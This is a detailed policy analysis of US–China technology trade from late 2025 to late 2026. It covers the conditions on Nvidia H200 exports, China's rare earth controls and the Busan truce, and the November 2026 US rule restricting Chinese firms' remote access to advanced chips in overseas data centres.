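On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after meeting Xi in Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the United States received 25% of the revenue. He offered AMD, Intel and other American companies the same terms. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
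| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | About 36,000 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | Up to 192 GB |
| Memory speed | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s |

The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. It is far better than the H20 for training models, which depends heavily on computing power. It is a smaller improvement for running them, because its memory is only a fifth faster than the H20's. Its total processing performance is about twice that of Huawei's Ascend 950.

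The B200 is 2.3 times as powerful as the H200, measured by TPP. Nvidia claims a wider gap for Blackwell Ultra, a later version. According to Climateer Invest (2025), the company says Blackwell Ultra trains models five times faster than Hopper, the H200's generation, and delivers ten times the H200's performance per watt when running DeepSeek's R1. Nvidia chose these comparisons to sell its new product, and they probably include gains from software and the links between chips, which TPP does not measure.

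### The conditions of January 2026

Before 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences for chips as powerful as the H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, allows case-by-case review if the exporter supplies nine certifications. Without them, BIS still refuses by default.

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. The B200 exceeds both. The memory limit addresses the weakness in earlier rules that had made the H20 so useful. BIS also restricted the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States, so Nvidia cannot design another chip to fall just under the limits, as it did with the A800 and the H20.

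An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the specifications before the chips leave the country. It may test a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in America and may earn nothing from the sale except its fee.

Under the volume cap, the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the H200s that Nvidia exports to China may not exceed half that of the H200s it has shipped for use in the United States since the chip's launch. Nvidia may therefore export one H200 to China for every two it has shipped for American use. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were exported under this rule, Nvidia must have supplied at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers. The cap will hardly grow if American buyers have moved to newer chips.

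Nvidia must also show that its exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity from American users. This condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority. Read strictly, the condition is hard to meet because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so a newly made H200 could well take the place of a Blackwell. Selling H200s already in stock would not displace Blackwell production.

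The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers, and must list any users in China and seven other countries who will rent the chips remotely. A buyer that sells cloud computing needs BIS's approval to share the parameters of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application. Taken literally, this condition would forbid Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and publishes open-weight models, to train those models on its H200s.

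The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no military user or organisation on the Entity List will have access to them, even remotely. BIS said in 2022 that such uses were hard to discover. It now relies on exporters to rule them out, although it promises to check their statements. Congress was about to give BIS at least $10 million to enforce the limits on who may use such chips, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

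### A tariff on exports, collected at import

The Trump administration used an import tariff because it could not charge Nvidia 25% for an export licence. American law forbids fees for processing these licences, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) points out, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The January rule covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to shipments from anywhere else. H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, therefore have to travel to the United States for their laboratory test before going to China. A proclamation that Trump signed on 14 January, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, imposes a 25% duty on them when they arrive. Companies that re-export imported goods can usually reclaim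 most of the duty, but the proclamation rules this out.

American users do not pay the tariff, because the proclamation exempts chips for data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other purposes in the United States. The tariff covers only chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory speed, one of which includes the H200 and the other the MI325X. An H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its slower memory puts it outside both ranges, so Nvidia could in principle apply to sell H100s to China without paying the 25%. The limits for the tariff and the licences are similar but not identical (Covington, 2026).

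Trump imposed the tariff under a law on imports that threaten national security, but in practice it mainly taxes chips that leave the country again for Chinese data centres. It also raises much less than the announcement suggested. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to 25 October 2026, on which the duty would be at most about $600 million.

### Beijing decides how many

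The Chinese government had begun to block the H200 by the time the American rule took effect. Mayer Brown reports that customs officers temporarily stopped clearing the chips in January 2026, and that officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy any unless necessary. Covington mentions exceptions for universities and other research institutions. According to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought China was "rejecting" the H200.

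Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not yet earned anything from the sales. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said then that she didn't know whether China would let any of the chips in. The delays came partly from fears for China's own chip industry and partly from cybersecurity concerns, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

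Beijing partly relented in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why Chinese chips were inadequate. The total might stay below 200,000, less than half the number of processors in some single data centres. Officials also wanted companies to keep the H200 for training and use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). DeepSeek had already split its work this way after failing to train a model on Huawei's chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the decision as a way to relieve a shortage while Chinese manufacturers caught up.

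In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what the United States would let them buy. Chinese regulators wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland but would let them ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Hong Kong suited both countries' rules because BIS has treated the city as part of China since 2020, so a delivery there can qualify for the easier licence, and the chips stay outside the Chinese customs border.

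This probably explains why so many chips ended up in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from early November, puts the number at 600,000, citing two unnamed people. That is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese buyers would pay about $27,000 per H200, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy only about 90,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted the rest as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

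### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On 17 November 2026 Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The company still had the American government's approval, according to a Bloomberg report that Deccan Chronicle published as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

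Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", in remarks reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. Orders may well have dwindled by then, but Chinese companies still wanted more chips than they had. Reuters had reported Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s in December 2025. By the end of October 2026 a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

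Chinese import policy is therefore the most likely explanation for the halt. Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while hundreds of thousands sat in Hong Kong. Politics in Washington may also have contributed. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Kress spoke a day after the government issued new export rules, and that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security the same day.

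China could block Nvidia's chips even if the United States had licensed their sale. A large sale would therefore have required the two governments to agree on how many to allow, but each was trying to prevent the outcome the other wanted. The Trump administration hoped to sell enough to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, without selling them the best ones. Chinese officials wanted enough to train good models, but not so many that companies would stop buying from Huawei.

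### Would the sales make China dependent?

Supporters of the sales care most about software. AI developers write their programs for particular chips, usually with Nvidia's CUDA tools, and moving to Huawei's system can take months of rewriting and testing. If Chinese companies can buy good American chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei has fewer customers to help it find and fix faults. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In April 2026 Huang said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

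This argument works only if American chips replace Chinese ones. Huawei already struggles to make enough chips, so it could probably sell everything it makes even if Nvidia sold more. An extra H200 would then add to China's total compute without reducing Huawei's sales. Beijing's policy adds to this effect because companies may import an H200 only for work that a Chinese chip can't do. Even so, the American strategy might partly succeed. Chinese developers find Nvidia hardest to replace for training, and a company that trains its best models with CUDA will keep engineers who know it.

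The simpler argument for the sales is revenue. Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, most of the jobs would be in design and software. Nvidia has also grown quickly without this market, reporting revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Sales to China in the following quarter equaled about 2.5% of that amount. Chinese revenue might matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

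The main objection is that the chips would give Chinese companies a lot of computing power. Even the small shipments are useful. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H800s DeepSeek used to train V3, so DeepSeek could repeat V3's main training run in about eleven days with 10,000 H200s at the same efficiency. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, if there are that many, have as much TPP as almost 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend 950s.

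Critics also doubt that the chips would stay in civilian hands. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a committee hearing on 14 January 2026 that private Chinese companies were "working to make their military more dominant by buying our chips". The required checks make an open sale to the army difficult, but they do less to stop a civilian company from developing a model on H200s and later adapting it for military use on other chips. No one knows how often this would happen.

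Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, worried about precedent and told the same hearing that Congress should undo the decision and set up "durable guardrails" against a repeat. The H20 and H200 decisions suggest that the government will loosen export limits in return for money. In April 2025 it considered the H20 too dangerous to sell without a licence. Eight months later it approved the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP, in return for a payment of 25%. Trump had already said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell. Defenders can reply that a fixed limit makes less sense as technology improves. By 2026 the H200 was two years old and a generation behind, though still better than most Chinese chips.

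### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 to give Congress a say in such sales. As first written, it would have made the administration notify Congress 30 days before licensing advanced AI chips for China, Russia and five other countries. Congress already reviews large arms exports in a similar way, and Mast argued that it should treat chips like missiles.

The bill gained support in both parties. In July 2026 lawmakers added it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, two other measures on exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. Senate Democrats criticised Trump's dealings with China over chips during Xi's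 visit in September (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*).

The bill's sponsors also needed the consent of Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who gave it on 3 December. By then the act had a much blunter provision, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

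Lawmakers like to attach other measures to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. If the proposed chip ban becomes law, Trump will find it much harder to offer Blackwell chips to Xi in trade talks. Nvidia could still seek licences for the H200, which is a generation older than the chips the ban targets, and Beijing would still decide how many to let in.

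## China's rare earth controls of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell certain goods containing Chinese rare earths, even from one foreign country to another. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff the next day. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in Busan and suspended the new controls, together with an American rule that had angered Beijing. Most of the October controls therefore never took effect. An earlier set, from April 2025, is still in force and limits what American companies can buy.

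### What rare earths are for

The rare earths are 17 metals: scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides. Most are fairly common, but they occur mixed together and are so chemically similar that a refinery needs hundreds of steps to separate them.

The most important use of rare earths is in neodymium magnets, the strongest permanent magnets on the market. A little dysprosium or terbium stops these magnets from weakening when they get hot. Lithography machines use neodymium magnets in the motors that position silicon wafers. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching machines with yttrium compounds, which resist corrosive gases, and chipmakers deposit thin films from metal discs called sputtering targets, some of which contain rare earths. Data centres use the magnets in hard drives and cooling fans, and erbium amplifies the light in the long optical cables between sites. Missiles and aircraft use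 samarium-cobalt magnets, which tolerate even more heat. According to a widely quoted Pentagon figure, an F-35 fighter contains more than 400 kg of rare earths.

China mines more than 60% of the world's rare earths and has about 90% of refining capacity, according to *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed* (2026). The International Energy Agency put China's share of magnet production at 94% in 2024. A new mine elsewhere is therefore of little use without a refinery and a magnet factory. Until April 2025, the largest American mine sent much of its ore to China for processing.

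### The escalation before October

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, MOFCOM began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium, samarium and yttrium, and for magnets containing these elements. Officials were slow to grant licences, and Chinese magnet exports to the United States fell to 46.4 tonnes in May. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week that month because it had run out of magnets.

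Washington blocked sales of chip design software to China because it thought Beijing was breaking a promise, made in Geneva in May, to lift its countermeasures. After talks in London in June, MOFCOM agreed to approve licences faster, and Washington lifted the software restrictions in July. Nvidia's H20 chip also returned to the Chinese market that summer, which Howard Lutnick linked to rare earths.

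On 29 September BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which extended the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed organisations. Before that, a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and American suppliers could sell to the subsidiary until BIS listed it too. The rule added about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025). Suppliers had to trace ownership themselves, so nobody had a complete list.

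The October controls came ten days after the affiliates rule and looked like retaliation. But MOFCOM said it wanted to keep rare earths out of foreign weapons and "better defend world peace", and it mentioned the affiliates rule only when responding to Trump's tariff threat. A package this large probably took longer than ten days to draft, so the ministry may have prepared it in advance and waited for an occasion to use it.

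### What MOFCOM announced

The ministry issued six announcements on export controls that day. One added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the seven elements already under control, bringing the total to 12 of the 17 rare earths. Others covered refining equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds. Another barred Chinese citizens from helping with rare earth mining, refining or magnet making abroad without a licence, according to ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*. The ministry also put 14 foreign organisations on its Unreliable Entity List, a blacklist for trade and investment, as Squire Patton Boggs noted. One of them was TechInsights, which had found TSMC's silicon in a Huawei processor.

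The most ambitious announcement was the sixth, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which applied to foreign companies. From 1 December, they would have needed a licence to export foreign-made magnets, parts containing them, or sputtering targets if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. They would also have needed a licence to export items made abroad with Chinese refining or magnet-making technology.

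At that threshold, a motor worth $10,000 would have needed a licence if it contained $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium. An EUV lithography machine worth $200 million would have needed one only if it contained $200,000 worth, which is probably more than it does. But ASML's suppliers would still have needed permission to send ASML the motors. It is unclear whether the notice also covered finished products. Its list includes only materials, components and modules, but the declaration that sellers had to pass on to their customers seems to include finished products.

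MOFCOM would normally have refused licences for foreign armed forces and for anything that might improve "military potential". It promised to decide case by case on three kinds of use:

- making or developing processors at 14 nm or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers
- making the machines, test equipment and materials for such chips
- developing AI with potential military uses

The notice does not define the last of these, and almost any capable model could qualify. It also counts Taiwan as outside the border for customs purposes, so the licences would have given Chinese officials a way to delay supplies to TSMC.

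Law firms quickly recognised that China's controls were modelled on American rules. Jones Day (2025) described Chinese versions of the foreign direct product rule and the "de minimis" rule, under which the United States controls foreign goods that contain more than a certain share of controlled American parts.

| What the control covers | China, October 2025 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled content | 0.1% of value | Usually 25%, 10% for a few countries, 0% for some items |
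| Foreign goods made with the country's technology | Rare earth refining and magnet making | Foreign direct product rule |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | 50% owned | 50% owned (affiliates rule) |
| Citizens working abroad | Rare earths and magnets | Advanced chips in China |
| Processors | 14 nm or below | 16 or 14 nm or below |

MOFCOM answered American complaints by pointing to the 0% threshold and to the length of the American control list, which has over 3,000 items compared with about 900 on China's. MOFCOM's charge of a double standard is fair, but the Chinese version would have been harder to enforce. BIS has years of practice at investigating foreign companies, while MOFCOM was using such powers for the first time, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. Any regulator would also have found it difficult to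 trace a few dollars' worth of dysprosium through several factories.

### The truce in Busan

On 10 October Trump announced the 100% tariff, to start on 1 November, and export controls on "all critical software". American shares had their worst day since April. MOFCOM then stressed that its controls were not bans and that civilian buyers would get licences. Negotiators worked out a deal in Kuala Lumpur, and the two presidents confirmed it on 30 October.

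| Government | What it suspended | Original end of the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 |
| United States | 24 percentage points of tariffs | 10 November 2026 |
| United States | Port fees on Chinese ships | November 2026 |
| China | The six announcements of 9 October | 10 November 2026 |
| China | Port fees on American ships | November 2026 |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 27 November 2026 |

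The United States also cut its fentanyl-related tariff by ten percentage points, and China suspended trade restrictions on some American companies. China's suspension of the rare earth controls began on 7 November, a day before the controls on the five new elements were due to start.

The two governments described the deal differently. The White House wrote in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals by issuing general licences, which let an exporter supply a customer repeatedly without applying each time. It called this the "de facto removal" of every control since 2023. MOFCOM mentioned only the measures of 9 October, which it would suspend while it worked to "study and refine specific plans". It did not mention general licences or any change to the April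 controls.

The two accounts also differed on smaller points. The White House listed exact soybean purchases and an end to Chinese investigations of American chip companies. MOFCOM mentioned only agricultural trade and "individual cases", but it claimed American commitments on investment that the White House did not list.

Later events were closer to the Chinese account. In December 2025 Reuters reported that at least three Chinese magnet makers had received general licences for some customers, but MOFCOM kept the licensing system. It also kept its ban on exporting dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American armed forces (GvW, 2025).

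### Promises and shipments in 2026

Trump raised the shortages with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The White House then announced that China would "address" American concerns about yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about China's limits on refining equipment and technology. The White House no longer mentioned eliminating the controls. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that Washington had accepted the licensing system. China's summary did not mention rare earths, according to S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026).

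China's magnet shipments to the United States reached 512 tonnes in August 2026, about 11 times the low of May 2025, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). That was still 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July. The consultancy Capital Economics suspected that China was testing the truce by approving licences slowly. But exports to Germany fell by 22% over the same year, so the August figure alone is weak evidence of pressure on Washington. Hsiao (2026) provides better evidence in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, finding that total exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 while sales to the United States and Japan stayed restricted.

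Magnet figures are also a poor guide to the worst shortages. Customs officers count all rare earth magnets together, including many that need no licence. Mining Weekly's *China agrees to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* reports that China has been strictest with yttrium and scandium, which chipmakers, aircraft manufacturers and arms companies need.

### Two more months

Trump and Xi extended the truce to 10 January 2027 at their Washington summit in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* (2026). Both governments made the extension official on 9 November. MOFCOM gave no details beyond the new date, AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) also postponed the US affiliates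 rule to 10 January.

China later also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced no new agreement on rare earths. Unless the two governments act again, the affiliates rule and the October controls will return on 10 January, and the ban will return on 27 January.

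### What China gained

The controls worked quickly because a car factory stops when it runs out of magnets. The April licensing rules closed factories within about seven weeks, and the October announcements brought a deal in three weeks, before most of the new measures had taken effect. American chip controls take years to have their full effect because a company that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones.

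The controls also cost China little. Its exports of rare earths, not counting magnets, were worth $82 million in October 2026, according to customs data in Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). Its chip exports that month were worth about 480 times as much.

In return, the United States suspended the affiliates rule. This was the clearest concession, because MOFCOM presented it as a direct exchange for the October controls. China also kept its April licensing system. The licences are useful in themselves, since applicants have to tell Chinese officials who their customers are and what they make. But the United States did not repeal the affiliates rule, and it kept its main controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Trump allowed H200 sales less than six weeks after Busan, though no public evidence shows that he did so in return for minerals.

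Using the controls also gives buyers a reason to depend less on China. In 2010, China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. The Japanese government then helped finance the Australian company Lynas, and manufacturers designed motors that needed less dysprosium. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from roughly 90% to 60% over the following decade. But Japan is still vulnerable. After Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, China tightened its controls on Japanese companies, and in August 2026 its magnet exports to Japan were 17% lower than a year before, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Exports of unwrought tungsten fell by 95%.

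New suppliers have begun to appear. In May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce separated dysprosium commercially. In July the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the largest American rare earth mine, and supported a factory that should bring the company's output to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. That is more than China now ships directly to the United States, but the factory is not due to open until 2028.

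Low prices are the greater danger to such projects. After the 2010 dispute, prices soared and then collapsed, and Molycorp, the previous owner of the American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Industry experts told S&P Global that easier Chinese exports could threaten billions of dollars of American government investment in the same way. The Pentagon has therefore guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, but only for neodymium and praseodymium, not for yttrium or scandium.

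## Chinese use of overseas data centres and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can still use them if somebody else buys and installs them abroad. American export controls covered where chips went and who received them, but until November 2026 they did not generally cover who used them over the internet. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and others rented chips this way, including types the United States would not have let them import.

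In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited data centres in most countries, but the Trump administration never enforced it. BIS published a replacement on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

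### From a contract to a trained model

Renting chips in overseas data centres was lawful because BIS did not treat it as an export. A chip in Norway, for example, does not move when a customer abroad uses it. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

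ByteDance has such an arrangement with Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore called Spring uses more than 2,000 B200s in Nscale's Norwegian data centre. A deal of this kind has four steps:

1. The data centre company buys the chips. A British company needed no American licence to install them in Norway.
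2. The Chinese company's subsidiary signs a contract to use them. It could not have bought them without a licence, because the 2023 rules also cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as Greenberg Traurig (2026) explains.
3. Engineers log in from China, upload their program and training data, and start the training run.
4. They download the finished model and run it on chips in China.

If ByteDance trained a model like DeepSeek's V3 on the Norwegian chips, the main run would take about 24 days at the same efficiency, because 2,000 B200s have the same total TPP as about 4,500 of the H800s that DeepSeek used. V3's parameters take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit a second can download in under two hours.

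Many Chinese companies train their models abroad and run them at home, because training needs more computing power, according to the Chinese magazine Caijing. The magazine also reports that, even before the new rule, it was illegal for a company on the Entity List to rent controlled chips without a licence, and for anyone to use a shell company to hide the renter's identity from the data centre or to smuggle the chips into China afterwards.

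Renting also gave Chinese companies a chance to use newer chips than they could buy. Some began negotiating for Nvidia's Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware. Rubin is two generations newer than the H200. But companies that rent depend on the owner's prices and on the laws of at least two other countries, and they can lose access at short notice.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

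*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, so there is no reliable total. The main American cloud companies could supply a lot, since they have about 80% of the world's advanced AI compute, but they use much of it themselves or rent it to American laboratories.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to compute equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, counting Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals. That is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers have sold. Epoch AI puts about 10% of that total, or 2 million, physically in China, which would leave about 800,000 for rentals abroad. This figure is very crude, because the two sources use different methods and ChinaTalk's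 range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Rentals abroad could therefore be negligible or exceed all the compute inside China.

Known contracts allow a rough check of the 800,000 figure. The Financial Times reported that Nscale had leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese customers, including 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia for Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). At $2 an hour for an H100, $3 billion would rent about 34,000 of them continuously for five years. Chinese companies would need more than 20 deals of that size to reach 800,000. That seems high, but there are many other providers.

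Much of the capacity is in Southeast Asia. The New York Times found that at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand belonged to projects whose builders had Chinese part-owners or customers (reported in Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). American banks, hedge funds and pension managers had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with such links. Caijing reports that contracted data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, though American companies also rent space there.

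### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), written from the viewpoint of an investor who disliked the rule, describes how it divided the world into three groups. A few close allies could import AI chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. More than 120 countries in between, including Malaysia and Singapore, would have had a national cap, which for most of them was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

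Buyers could import chips outside the cap in several ways. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), any single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. For larger projects, companies from the United States and certain allies could get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, while companies from other countries could get one for specified places (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). BIS would have learned who ran most of the large data centres abroad and could have set conditions on their customers. TechSpot reports that the rule would have treated leasing restricted compute to Chinese companies as a violation.

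Most companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments had protested. The caps would have constrained many friendly countries in order to restrict Chinese customers in some of them, and a government that cannot get enough American chips has a reason to look for chips from other countries.

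The replacement took 18 months. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

The delay also left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence to buy advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some subsidiaries may already have bought Blackwell chips without a licence, but that Trump officials disputed whether a gap in the rules had ever existed. The guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already had, but Holland & Knight (2026) noted that it did not define the term.

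### Pressure on the Commerce Department

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips abroad, referring to Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. Renting them from a Thai company would probably have been legal. According to Caijing, foreign media reported in early August that BIS's enforcement staff had begun examining rentals as well as smuggling, and many people thought his accusation had prompted the inquiry.

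The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, had helped Chinese customers evade US export controls. Megaspeed said it obeyed the law, and Nvidia said it had found no sign that the chips had been diverted.

On 12 November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The affair drew attention to how the government had supervised Nvidia's partners, and Reuters reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came under intense pressure for not acting. The affair is not in itself evidence that either company broke export rules.

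The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule four days after the resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content, since lawyers already expected a rule on remote access and few agencies could write one this detailed in four days. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

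### What the new rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule's main provision covers data centres that provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Anyone who supplies advanced chips knowing that they are going to such a data centre needs a licence, and BIS decides each application on its merits. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, or about 330 B200s, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip server racks.

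ByteDance's chips in Norway come to at least six times the threshold. Tencent's in Indonesia come to at least 18 times, because a GB300 is faster than a B200. A company that stayed just under the threshold could still repeat V3's main training run, but the run would take almost five months instead of 24 days.

Because a customer might rent 750 H100s in each of ten places, BIS counts data centres together if their operators have linked them to share work and data as one system. Chips in ten unconnected buildings would be of little use for one large training run, but would work well for running finished models or many small experiments.

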